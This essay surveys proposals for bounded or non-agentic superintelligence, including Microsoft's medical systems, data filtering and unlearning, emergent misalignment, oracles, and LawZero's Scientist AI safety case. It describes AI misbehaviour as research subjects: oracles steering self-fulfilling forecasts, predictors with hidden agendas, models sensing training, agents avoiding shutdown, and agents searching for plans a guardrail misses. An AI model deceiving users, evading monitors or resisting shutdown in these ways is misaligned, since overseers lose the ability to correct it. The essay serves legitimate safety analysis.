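MAI-DxO is specific to medicine in its instructions and in the three actions it can take, which are asking questions, ordering tests and giving diagnoses. These limits are useful because they leave the system no way to send emails or move money. But the underlying model, o3, can still write software or argue about politics when someone gives it other instructions. The example therefore gives little support to Suleyman's claim that domain-specific systems are easier to align. If a superhuman successor to o3 had a reason to mislead its users, it would have the same reason while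 playing a doctor, and the same model would also play the colleague assigned to challenge its diagnosis.

This might trouble Drexler less, because he wants systems with bounded tasks but accepts that they may have broad knowledge. The panel resembles his coordinated services from the outside. Bounded tasks aren't enough for Bagiński's proposal, because he wants the system to lack the dangerous abilities.

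### What Microsoft built next

The team's models have since become more general. Suleyman (2026) announced seven models in June 2026 in *Building a hill-climbing machine*. Those for transcription, voice and images are narrow, but the main one, MAI-Thinking-1, is a general reasoning model. It has about a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) and uses 35 billion of them at a time. Microsoft says it equals Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a software engineering test and scores 97% on a 2025 mathematics competition (Free Press Journal, *Microsoft Unveils Seven In-House AI Models At Build 2026*, 2026).

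Microsoft offers to specialise these models afterwards by training them on records of a customer's own work. It is also developing a healthcare model with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. This project is its closest to the medical superintelligence Suleyman described, but it is meant to combine the clinic's data and expertise with Microsoft's foundational AI, which suggests a general model with medical training added. Ali Farhadi, who leads the superintelligence team, told Foley (2026, *Microsoft 2.5*) that Microsoft will likewise build its own frontier models and tune them for particular industries.

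In October 2026, Microsoft announced MAI-Base-2, a base model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Suleyman told employees that it outperformed the model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and took a quarter of the computing power to train, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report. Microsoft made the comparison privately, so outsiders can't check it. Seven more models followed in November. In *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026), Microsoft AI promises to keep customers "at the frontier of capability" and let them run engineering agents around the clock. One of the seven specialises in cybersecurity, a field that is narrow but can still be dangerous.

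None of this strictly contradicts the 2025 essay, which said only that systems would "tend towards" particular domains. But when Suleyman restated the aim in June 2026, he described tools that stay under human oversight and serve human goals, without mentioning domains. That September, Microsoft AI opened a consultation on a code of conduct for its models (*Humanist AI in practice*, 2026). A code of conduct can guide how a general model behaves without making it narrow. Commercial pressure also favors general systems, since customers want help with many kinds of work.

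### Systems with only one ability

AlphaFold is a better example of a system limited by domain. It takes the sequence of amino acids in a protein and predicts the positions of the atoms. Google DeepMind trained it on protein sequences and structures, and it doesn't process language, so a user can't ask it for anything else. A chemist could misuse a predicted structure, but AlphaFold itself can't make plans or deceive anyone. Bagiński cites it as proof that a system can bring large benefits without being able to cause a catastrophe on its own.

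Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* describes AGI as the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, and argues that systems with all three are the hardest to control. AlphaFold has intelligence but little autonomy or generality. A robotic lawnmower has only autonomy, and a self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would have autonomy and intelligence but little generality. MAI-DxO restricts o3's autonomy but not its generality. If a hospital later let the system prescribe drugs and manage its own budget, little of that restriction would remain.

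Language models can be narrow too. In *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues trained a model to analyse how beams bend under a load. It has 37.5 million parameters, about 75,000 times fewer than MAI-Base-2. Its training data came from physics simulations, so it never learned to discuss politics or write a persuasive letter. All its answers had the required structure. Its perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, was 1.08, and a perfect score is 1. Neither result directly measures how often the final calculation is right.

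Leitão Filho and colleagues suggest that narrowness also makes a model more reliable. Their conjecture is

*R* × *C* ≤ *f*(*B*)

where *R* is reliability within a domain, *C* is the range of domains covered, *B* is the computing budget and *f* is a function that increases with the budget. On a fixed budget that is fully used, a model that covers half as much could be up to twice as reliable. They haven't proved this, and a general model with a much larger budget could still win. Their related argument that specialists do better also assumes that domains are fairly independent. If learning biology improves a model's chemistry, leaving biology out has a price.

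AlphaFold and the beam model both work on problems with clear inputs and outputs, and had plenty of correct examples to learn from. Much of drug development is less clearly defined. Someone has to choose which protein to target, reconcile trials that disagree and decide whether a side effect is tolerable. A narrow tool can speed up one step while people do the rest. A system that did all of it would need much broader knowledge, and would probably be built on a general model.

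### Do narrow abilities need a general mind?

Yudkowsky's objection to domain limits applies to systems of this broader kind. In Arbital's *Limited AGI*, he points out that an AGI would not have one handmade module for thinking about cars and another for planes. The same general machinery would produce both abilities, so nobody could make the system very good at one and poor at the other. If training always raised chemistry and persuasion together in the earlier illustration, the system would become dangerous just above 6 on each, before it reached the 8 in chemistry that drug discovery requires. No training method would then lead to the zone, even though it would still exist.

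Yudkowsky doesn't rule out such limits, but he thinks designers need to understand a system's internal processes well enough to know which abilities can naturally be separated. He criticises proposals to remove "drive" or "emotion" from an AGI because they assume that it has such parts. He also prefers a system that never carries out a dangerous search to one that carries it out and reliably returns a safe answer. Instrumental convergence makes limiting a system harder, because the system may have reasons to extend its own abilities in many different places, and the designer would have to remove all of those reasons.

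AlphaFold doesn't refute this, because its developers didn't make it by removing abilities from a general system. Experiments on language models are more relevant. They show that developers can withhold some kinds of knowledge from a model, but abilities and behaviour are harder to keep separate.

### Leaving knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether developers could keep a model from learning about biological weapons by removing the relevant documents before training. Their filter flagged documents containing suspicious terms, then used a classifier to decide which of these to discard. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the filtered data and some on the full data. Those trained on the filtered data showed much less knowledge of biological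 threats, and the team saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge, as someone might after downloading a model to misuse it. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. Safeguards added to finished models failed more than ten times sooner.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medical ability as a whole by filtering the training data. Filtering individual tokens did less damage to other abilities than discarding entire documents, and the method worked better on larger models. The largest model they trained would need about 7,000 times as much computing power to make up for the filtering. This is good evidence against the strongest form of Yudkowsky's objection, since the models lost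 medical ability while keeping most of their general ability.

However, both experiments used models far smaller than MAI-Base-2 and removed subjects that a filter can recognise in text. Persuasion is harder to filter because it occurs in novels, advertisements, scientific papers and ordinary conversation. Researchers don't yet know which kinds of ability data filtering can prevent. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Bagiński's laboratory assistant searches the internet, so it might find the information that filtering removed. A superhuman system might also work out missing facts from the chemistry and biology it was allowed to learn.

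### Removing knowledge afterwards

Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so developers would like to remove knowledge from a finished one, which is called machine unlearning. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li et al., 2024) introduced 3,668 multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone develop biological, chemical or cyber weapons. It also proposed an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text and preserves that activity for ordinary text. In one seven-billion-parameter model, the method lowered the score on the biology questions from about 64% to 31%, where guessing would score 25%. The model's score on a broad test of general knowledge fell by only about one percentage point.

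Łucki and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, recovered most of the knowledge that these figures suggested was gone. They did it with light modifications to the model, including a very small amount of training on unrelated material. That material contained none of the missing facts, so the model must still have had them.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether unlearning erases facts from a model. They applied unlearning to a set of facts, retrained the model on some of them, and asked it about the rest. They chose the facts so that learning some would not help anyone guess the others. If unlearning had erased the facts, the model should still have failed on the ones it wasn't retrained on, but it recovered 88% of its original accuracy. Later methods do better, but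 even the best resist only a few hundred steps of determined retraining.

The difference between hidden and missing knowledge matters for a bounded superintelligence even if no outsider tampers with it. Its developers will keep training it, and ordinary updates might accidentally restore a suppressed ability, so they would have to repeat their tests after every update. Filtering the training data gives a stronger limit, but the developers must decide what to exclude before training starts.

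### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers who specialise a general model usually fine-tune it, which means training it further in the chosen field. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, showed that this can change a model's behaviour far outside that field. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and received code with a security flaw, without any warning. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

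In control experiments, models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. So the flawed code alone wasn't enough to cause the change. A plausible explanation is that the original examples taught the model to act like someone who harms the people they are supposed to help, and that this carried over to other subjects.

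Edward Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect in different models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. A later version of Betley and colleagues' work, published in *Nature* in 2026, reports rates of up to 50% in more capable models.

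These experiments used harmful examples on purpose, so they don't show that ordinary specialisation makes a model dangerous. The secure-code control suggests that it usually doesn't. The damage may also be easy to repair. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) identified internal patterns associated with the bad behaviour and found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore a model. But developers have to notice the damage before they can repair it. A hospital that fine-tuned a general model on records containing systematically bad advice might test it only on medicine and miss the changes in its answers on other subjects.

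## Can a superintelligence answer questions without pursuing goals?

If nobody can cleanly separate a general system's abilities, a designer might keep them all and remove the system's goals instead. The system could then understand persuasion and computer security as well as chemistry, because it would have no goals of its own to pursue with that knowledge. People would ask it questions and decide for themselves what to do with the answers.

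### Tools and oracles

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, for neglecting the possibility that a superintelligence could answer questions without pursuing goals. He contrasted tools with agents, and *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reposts his example of a tool, Google Maps, which has no utility it tries to maximise.

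An agent and a tool may score the available actions in the same way and find the best one. The agent then executes that action, while the tool only displays it and the reasons for choosing it. For example, a tool that looked for tuberculosis drugs would show researchers a ranked list of compounds, while an agent with the same ranking would buy the chemicals.

The oracle that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom described in the same year may have goals. So much of the early work on oracles dealt with how to confine a superintelligence to a sealed computer and still get useful answers from it. Karnofsky's tool wouldn't need to be confined, since it would have no goal that escaping would serve.

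Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* treats Karnofsky's tool as a kind of planning oracle. Yudkowsky worried that searching for good plans may be dangerous, no matter who carries them out. A route planner searches a road map for the shortest journey, and the driver can judge the result at a glance. A plan to eliminate tuberculosis might have thousands of steps, too many for a user to check one by one. The system would have to predict the effects of each plan, including the effect on the person reading it, and would need a criterion for choosing which plan to show.

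Suppose a system answers questions by searching for the answer its user is most likely to approve. If an honest account of the best plan would win approval 80% of the time and a misleading account 95% of the time, the search returns the misleading one. The user then receives a manipulative answer, even though nobody gave the system a goal of deceiving and it doesn't carry out plans itself.

This is a serious problem for any tool that ranks its outputs by their effects on people. A program could avoid it by ranking answers only by how likely they are to be true, without considering what happens when someone reads them. Whether such a program could be useful enough to compete with agents is partly an economic question. But ranking by accuracy can also be dangerous, depending on how the designer measures it.

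### Forecasts that make themselves true

Suppose a regulator asks an oracle how likely it is that depositors will rush to withdraw their money from a bank, and publishes the answer. Forecasts of 10% and 99% would both be accurate, because a forecast of 10% would keep most depositors calm and make the chance of a run 10%, while a forecast of 99% would cause a panic and make the chance 99%.

A common way to score a forecast is by its squared error, where the outcome counts as 1 if the run happens and 0 if it doesn't. When the forecast equals the true probability *p*, the expected error is

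*p* × (1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*) × *p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

This gives an expected error of 0.09 for the calm forecast and 0.0099 for the alarming one. An oracle whose training rewards the accuracy of its published forecasts would therefore learn to cause the run, because doing so cuts its expected error by a factor of nine. It needs no goal about banks, since a near-certain outcome is easier to predict. Other standard scoring rules also favor near-certain outcomes. Short training episodes like BoMAI's would help only if the reward arrived before the run could start.

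*Underspecification of Oracle AI* discusses how an oracle should choose between several forecasts when each would come true if the oracle gave it. The designer could tell it to pick the forecast that is best for humanity, but would then have to teach it what is good for humanity, which building an oracle was meant to avoid. The post instead recommends a "consequence-blind" oracle, which ignores the effects of its own forecast when choosing what to say. It treats the rest of the world as fixed, so only one forecast is valid.

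### An AI modelled on a scientist

The most developed proposal for such a system is the "Scientist AI" that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues describe in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would explain what it observes and estimate probabilities, but wouldn't try to change anything. Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and ways to act on the world, and that removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. As a precaution, they want to both remove the goals and restrict the system's actions to reporting probabilities.

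A goal here means a preference that doesn't follow from the evidence. A chess program prefers winning to losing, although nothing about the board makes one better than the other. A program trained only to estimate how often White wins has no such preference. By this definition, a language model that has only learned to predict text has no goals either, but developers usually add some later when they train it to follow instructions and please its users.

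The Scientist AI has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. The world model weighs each theory *T* by Bayes' rule:

P(*T* | data) ∝ 2^(−*L*) × P(data | *T*)

Here *L* is the length of the theory in bits, so each extra bit halves the theory's starting probability. The second factor is how well the theory predicts the data. To answer a question, the system averages all the theories' predictions, using these weights. Suppose two theories about a new tuberculosis drug are equally short and fit the trials equally well, but one predicts liver damage in 40% of patients and the other in none. The Scientist AI would give a patient a 20% chance of liver damage. A model trained in the ordinary way can settle on either theory, so it might predict no liver damage.

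No computer can average over every theory, so the inference machine would be a neural network that approximates that average. Bengio and colleagues note that the methods they hope to use had so far handled only short theories in particular fields. The network would also keep no memory between questions, which would make it harder for a hidden goal to persist.

To deal with self-fulfilling forecasts, the researchers suggest asking about an imaginary world in which the answer has no influence. The regulator would ask how likely a run would be if someone deleted the forecast unread. The oracle then has nothing to gain from an alarming answer. But people would read the answer in the real world, so a forecast of 30% that was right for the imaginary world would be wrong for the real one if publishing it raised the risk to 60%. They therefore want a second copy of the system to assess whether releasing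 the answer would do harm. The imaginary world must also be possible given the system's information, because a probability conditional on something impossible is zero divided by zero, and any answer would fit.

Another risk is that one of the theories contains an agent with its own agenda, which predicts the data well in order to gain influence later. Bengio and colleagues reply that the agenda would make the theory longer. Ten extra bits would divide its starting probability by 1,024. That is a small penalty, because a theory could make up for it by predicting the whole dataset slightly better. Their argument depends more on the claim that scheming wouldn't improve the predictions and would use up computation that a theory without such an agent could use to improve accuracy. They say this threat needs more research.

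### Telling facts from claims

Bengio now leads research at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal that is developing the Scientist AI. In July 2026 the group published a formal safety case for it, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The paper begins with the training data, because a model that learns to imitate human writing may also learn to imitate human motives.

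Before training, a program would label every record as either a factual observation or a communication act. Factual observations include direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven statements. Almost everything else counts as a communication act, which records that a source said something at a particular time. For example, the data would contain the true statement that the Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that the Earth accelerates upwards at 9.8 m/s², but not the claim itself.

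The predictor must then explain why people made these claims. Whenever someone asserts something, a component called the Explainer has to include the truth of the assertion among the possible causes, and the predictor assigns it a probability. Suppose one compound in five of a certain type kills the tuberculosis bacterium. A laboratory will announce success 90% of the time if the compound works, and 30% of the time if it doesn't. After one announcement, the probability that the compound works is

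(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 43%

If a second laboratory independently announces the same result, the probability rises to 69%. The predictor treats it as certain that both announcements occurred, but not that they are right about the compound. One fact can explain many reports across languages and years, so Bengio and colleagues expect theories built on facts to do better than theories that explain each report separately.

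They argue informally for this assumption and haven't built the labelling program. They intend to train the predictor from scratch, because an existing language model would already have learned to imitate people.

A variable labelled "the compound works" could instead come to mean "most experts would say the compound works", which fits nearly all the same data and differs only where the experts are wrong. Those are the cases where a superhuman system would be most valuable. Researchers use the term "eliciting latent knowledge" for the general problem of getting a system to report what it has worked out when training only checks it against what people can observe. Bengio and colleagues hope that requiring consistent answers across paraphrases, translations, measurements and contradictions will give the variable its intended meaning. They accept that this is only a partial solution, since a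 network might contain beliefs that it can't express in words.

### No stake in the outcome

The second part of the design is consequence invariance, which informally means that training must never reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. The predictor may learn to forecast those effects, but the effects can't influence which predictor the developers end up with. This rules out the training that taught the oracle to cause bank runs. It also rules out less obvious feedback, such as saving several versions of the predictor, trying them all on the public and keeping the one whose forecasts came true most often. Developers may still record what happened after a release and add it to the data for a later training run.

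The formal definition uses symmetry. Let σ be a relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for a coin that nobody has tossed yet. For a predictor *Q*, let σ*Q* be the predictor that results from relabelling its questions in the same way. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ,

P(σ*Q*ₜ | σ*Q*ₜ₋₁) = P(*Q*ₜ | *Q*ₜ₋₁)

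where *Q*ₜ is the predictor after step *t*. In other words, swapping two futures that the prior can't tell apart makes no difference to training except for the labels. A training rule that favoured predictors whose publication led to heads would fail this test, because after the swap it would favour tails.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The predictor publishes the probability of an upward move, and if it publishes any forecast between 25% and 75%, the actual probability becomes the one it forecast. A predictor with a hidden preference for the number 5 could forecast 75% whenever the number was below 5 and 25% whenever it was above. Every forecast would be accurate, and the number would drift to 5 and stay near it. A predictor that is itself consequence-invariant can't do this, because it has to treat positive and negative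 numbers as mirror images. If it pushes the number up at 3, it must push it down at −3, and at 0 it can't push it either way.

The protection has gaps even in this small example. The mirror leaves 0 where it is, so the predictor could still steer the number towards 0 from both sides. The definition constrains a predictor only where such symmetries exist, and the researchers haven't worked out how many there are in realistic cases. They have proved that the ideal Bayesian answers are consequence-invariant. They impose the condition on training rather than on the network because a half-trained network's errors won't be symmetrical, so the network almost certainly isn't consequence-invariant. How the formal definition relates to the informal rule is still an open question.

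The scaffold, ordinary code that controls what the predictor releases, chooses which self-fulfilling forecast to publish, because invariant training doesn't determine that either. The scaffold searches for a forecast that remains correct after people have read it, and if there are several, it may choose the one with the lowest predicted harm. For the bank, it would publish 10%. Somebody still has to define harm, as they would for an oracle told to choose what is best for humanity, but the definition would be in code that people can inspect.

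Sometimes no forecast would remain accurate once published. Suppose the government will rescue the bank only if the forecast is 50% or more, and the risk is 5% with a rescue and 90% without one. The scaffold would then choose the forecast with the smallest error, which is just under 50%. That forecast is wrong by about 40 percentage points and leaves the bank without a rescue. Putting consistency first can therefore lead to a poor choice, which the scaffold's check for harm would have to catch.

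### How likely is a dangerous predictor?

That check, the guardrail, uses the predictor's own estimates. The designers specify a harmful event. For each answer, the guardrail compares the chance of that event if the system releases the answer with the chance if it stays silent. It measures the difference in log-odds, which are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for a probability *p*. If the risk of a bank run is 10% under silence and would be 99% after an alarming forecast, the forecast would raise the log-odds from −2.2 to 4.6. The guardrail withholds any answer that would raise the log-odds by more than a set amount.

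A predictor is dangerous, in the paper's sense, if it would raise the risk of the harmful event too far over its whole period of use, even with the guardrail in place. To do that, it would have to keep underestimating the harm its answers cause. The main theorem limits the probability that training produces such a predictor:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

All possible predictors can be sorted into bands by how far their answers are from the ideal Bayesian ones. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training. *C* is the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band. If *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion at every stage of training.

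The proof is short. Within each band, the original share is at most *R* and the trained share is at most *C* times the original share, so the trained share is at most *CR*. Averaging over the bands gives the result. The theorem is therefore reassuring only to the extent that there are good reasons to think *C* and *R* are small.

The case for a small *R* is that serious harm would need many errors that fit together. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot damage 100 people, it might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of them. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be

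(1/100)^10,000 = 10^(−20,000)

They stress that this number is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Independence is doubtful here because errors often have a common cause. If one predictor in a million had a blind spot for gradual manipulation, that flaw alone could produce all 10,000 errors, and the share would be about one in a million. The paper's appendix describes a version of this problem, in which the estimate gets much worse if harmful errors coincide with changes that hardly affect the training score.

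*C* should be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points towards dangerous predictors. Any concentration would have to come from an accidental link between danger and something training does reward, such as coherence. This argument is plausible, but training is a powerful search, and whether it creates such links is an empirical question. Nobody can calculate *C* or *R* directly. *R* is especially hard to estimate for accurate predictors, since an untrained network almost never gives accurate answers, which leaves very few examples to examine.

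Readers who doubt that *C* is small can fall back on a weaker result. With enough computing power, the predictor's answers approach the ideal Bayesian ones, and the predictor is then safe if a system using those ideal answers would be safe. Checking each answer alone doesn't establish that such a system would be safe, because small risks can accumulate. If each of 1,000 answers raised the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01 and the increases added up, a risk of one in a million would become about 2%. A designer would need to limit the total increase in risk over the whole period of use as well as the increase from each answer.

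### What the safety case covers

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement accompanying the paper, says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. The argument supports this for the predictor alone, since training that moves it closer to the Bayesian answers should make it both more accurate and less able to deceive. A user of the whole system would still face a trade-off, because a stricter guardrail withholds more answers, including useful ones.

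The theorem is about a predictor that develops hidden goals. It doesn't cover people who use honest answers to do harm, or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. If the data contain no sign that a drug is dangerous, the ideal Bayesian answer may be wrong, and the guardrail will let it through. The theorem also leaves out harms that need only one bad answer, attackers who design questions to cause errors, data that someone selected to steer the system, and groups of predictors that interact.

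The July paper contains no experiments but proposes some. Researchers could test whether a predictor distinguishes "the compound works" from "a laboratory said the compound works", including in fields where the training data consist almost entirely of claims. They could also train many predictors and search for dangerous ones with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, but finding none would do little to confirm it.

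In an experiment listed on LawZero's *Research* page, Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed the internal activity of existing language models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, while they processed a particular sentence, then asked them which sentence had been affected. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. With examples in the prompt, they could also learn to distinguish random noise from dropout, a disturbance that developers use during training. A model might therefore be able to detect that it is in training and behave differently afterwards. The experiment didn't test a Scientist AI, which would have no incentive to do this if the theory is right.

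### Putting the predictor in a system that acts

A predictor can estimate how likely a compound is to cure tuberculosis, but it needs a candidate compound to evaluate. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview, describes a generator that proposes ideas and a neutral estimator that evaluates them. The whole system remains close to Karnofsky's tool if the generator only proposes molecules, but it is an agent if the generator proposes actions and another program carries them out.

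Turning a predictor into an agent takes very little extra code. According to the 2025 Scientist AI proposal, a user could repeatedly ask the predictor what an agent would do to achieve some goal, and have a program execute each answer. Adding the results to the next question would give the combined system the memory and awareness of its situation that the predictor lacks. The predictor would still have no goals, and every answer could be honest, but the combined system would pursue the user's goal. The danger from instrumental convergence would then return, because an accurate prediction of what a very capable agent would do may include gathering resources and avoiding shutdown.

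LawZero wants to put any such agency in code that people can audit, and to use the predictor to block harmful actions. It also wants to use the predictor as a guardrail for other companies' agents. Bengio and colleagues require a guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it supervises, since a more capable agent might find ways around it.

The agent's search creates a problem that the theorem doesn't address. Suppose the guardrail catches 999 out of every 1,000 harmful plans, and its misses are scattered at random. An agent that submits 5,000 different harmful plans, because each would serve its goal, will get at least one approved with probability

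1 − 0.999^5,000 ≈ 99.3%

This can happen even if the predictor's errors don't fit together, because the agent finds and exploits them. The case for a small *R* relied on many errors being unlikely to line up by chance, so it is much weaker here. Yudkowsky's concern about searching for good answers applies again, with the guardrail instead of the user evaluating the results. A scaffold could limit the number of attempts or stop the agent after its first rejected plan, but the agent might predict which plans would pass before submitting any.

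An agent looking for permitted ways to reach its goal would also optimise against whatever definition of harm it had. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition able to withstand this would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, and that their theorem doesn't need a perfect one. A guardrail that averages over several interpretations of "harm" would make loopholes harder to find, as long as each loophole counts as harm under at least one plausible interpretation.

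The researchers allow the system to use tools such as databases and simulations if the results only help the predictor answer the current question. New documents must go through the same labelling of facts and claims as the training data. If developers trained the predictor on how well its actions turned out, as they usually do with agents, it would no longer be consequence-invariant and the safety case would not apply. LawZero says it is now researching agentic extensions. These will also need a safe default, because an agent halfway through an operation or driving a car can't make the situation safe just by declining to answer.

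## How much of human values must a bounded system know?

LawZero's guardrail needs a definition of harm, and so does any system that acts on orders. A system that treats cancer has to know what counts as a cure and which ways of achieving it are unacceptable. In Arbital's entry on task-directed AGI, Yudkowsky suggests that describing "cure cancer" well enough to rule out dead patients and other side effects might be simpler than describing everything people value. He says this restriction might turn an "impossibly difficult" problem into an "insanely difficult" one.

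A sovereign's decisions could affect every part of the future, so anything its goal leaves out might be lost. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines a designer who gives an AI rough copies of ten out of 245 human drives. The AI would disregard the other 235, and might protect people from harm by taking away their liberty. The decisions of a system that treats one tumour and leaves everything else alone would rarely involve most of those drives.

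### Ambitious and narrow value learning

Nobody can write down everything people want, so designers hope that a system could learn it. In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Christiano describes two extremes. An ambitious learner works out what its user wants in the very long run. If the user died tomorrow, it could keep pursuing their goals, and if humanity disappeared, it could rebuild the kind of civilisation people would want. A narrow learner picks up the user's more immediate aims, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. It may correct mistakes that the user would recognise, but it doesn't replace the user's plans with very different ones.

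Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is an ambitious target. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. His "volition" is box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts. CEV extends this idea to everyone alive and to moral questions. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together, and it would act where their answers agree. In the example from Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, nearly everyone might agree that they don't want to become paperclips, so the AI would prevent that, but it would not intervene on pizza toppings, where people might disagree.

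A small mistake in such a design could be disastrous. One way to combine conflicting wishes is a negotiation in which a randomly chosen person becomes dictator if the talks fail. Thomas Cederborg found a flaw in this, which Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2023. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create hell for everyone else. The other 99% want much the same good future, which is worth 1 to each of them, while hell is worth −100. If the talks fail, an ordinary person can expect

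0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

Ordinary people would therefore prefer a future worth nothing to a failed negotiation, and the 1% could demand all the resources in return for not creating hell. Yudkowsky no longer recommends CEV for anyone's first advanced AI. He thinks that first AI should probably be a task-directed system.

*Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) raises the more basic difficulty that a system seems to need some further standard to judge between supposedly final values. A narrow learner largely avoids this problem because its user supplies the standard.

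However, a narrow learner isn't necessarily a bounded system. Christiano's examples of what it might learn include the aim of acquiring resources and influence for its user, which it could pursue with all its ingenuity. He counts this as an advantage, since the user could keep up with competitors and still control whatever the AI gained. But acquiring influence has no end point, so a designer who wants a bounded system also has to make sure that its aim can be completed.

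### One patient's cancer

Suppose a hospital tells a system to cure one woman's cancer without harming her. A first version of the goal might assign a score of 1 if her body contains no living cancer cells on 1 June, and 0 otherwise. The system could then score 1 by killing her. Adding "and she is alive" rules that out but still allows a permanent coma. Adding "and nothing has injured her" rules out the coma, but also every useful treatment, because surgery cuts the patient and chemotherapy poisons healthy cells.

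Short instructions about consent and side effects fail in similar ways:

| | Short instruction | Where it fails | What the system must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Don't injure the patient | It forbids surgery and chemotherapy | Which injuries heal, and which are worth accepting for a better chance of a cure |
| Consent | Get her agreement first | She could sign after a misleading explanation | What she would want to know, whether she has understood it, and that she may change her mind |
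| Side effects | Change nothing else | It forbids her return to work and family | Which changes are part of a cure, and which need permission, such as using another patient's medicine |

The patient can supply some of this knowledge herself. Suppose treatment A cures 80% of patients like her, while treatment B cures 85% but always causes infertility. If a cure is worth 1 and infertility costs *w*, B is better when

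0.85 − *w* > 0.80, which means *w* < 0.05

No medical fact determines *w*, and patients differ over it. The system can ask for her answer, so it doesn't need to know it in advance, but it does need to know that fertility is worth asking about and that the colour of the tablets probably isn't. Two treatments differ in thousands of ways, and a system that didn't know what people care about couldn't tell which differences to mention.

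This is a lot to know, but the system doesn't need a view on how many people should exist or what to do with other galaxies. Doctors treat cancer without settling those questions. Yudkowsky's claim therefore looks right for treating one patient. It is less clearly right when the order is to cure cancer everywhere, because that would lengthen millions of lives and change families, pensions and politics. Somebody has to judge whether those changes are welcome, and Yudkowsky leaves that to the people who give the order.

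### The exchange on Arbital

In the comments on Arbital, Christiano questioned whether the restriction was worth having. He compared a genie with an "act-based" agent, not with a sovereign. An act-based agent relies on predictions of what its user would want it to do next. Arbital lists several versions, including one that takes the action its user would most approve of and one that takes the action its user would order.

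Christiano argued that a designer could convert any safe genie into what he called a pseudo-genie. When the original would consult a person, the pseudo-genie does so only with a small probability, and otherwise predicts the person's answer and acts on it. He claimed that the pseudo-genie could fail catastrophically only if a prediction was wrong or if the original genie would have failed too. Insisting on real orders would therefore provide "relatively little safety at a great cost".

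The drawback is that the genie needs a person for every medium- or long-term decision. That person may need advice from other AI systems, which also need people to make decisions for them. If each decision depended on three others, the tenth layer of advice would require 3¹⁰, or 59,049, decisions. Christiano also doubted that the genie could work with less knowledge. He saw little hope for a rule such as "do no harm" unless the system predicted what the user would call harm, and a system that could predict this could predict orders about as well.

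Yudkowsky agreed that this was the core of their disagreement. He thought a cautious genie could make a burrito without being able to predict what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society. It also wouldn't need a full understanding of harm. It could try to avoid needless effects, which is the purpose of impact measures, and report any large effects it expected. The user would then decide which were harmful. Yudkowsky thought it more than 50% likely that a sovereign would be much harder to build. He allowed that nearly all the difficulty might lie in getting an AI to do anything its designers specify, in which case the restriction would save very little work.

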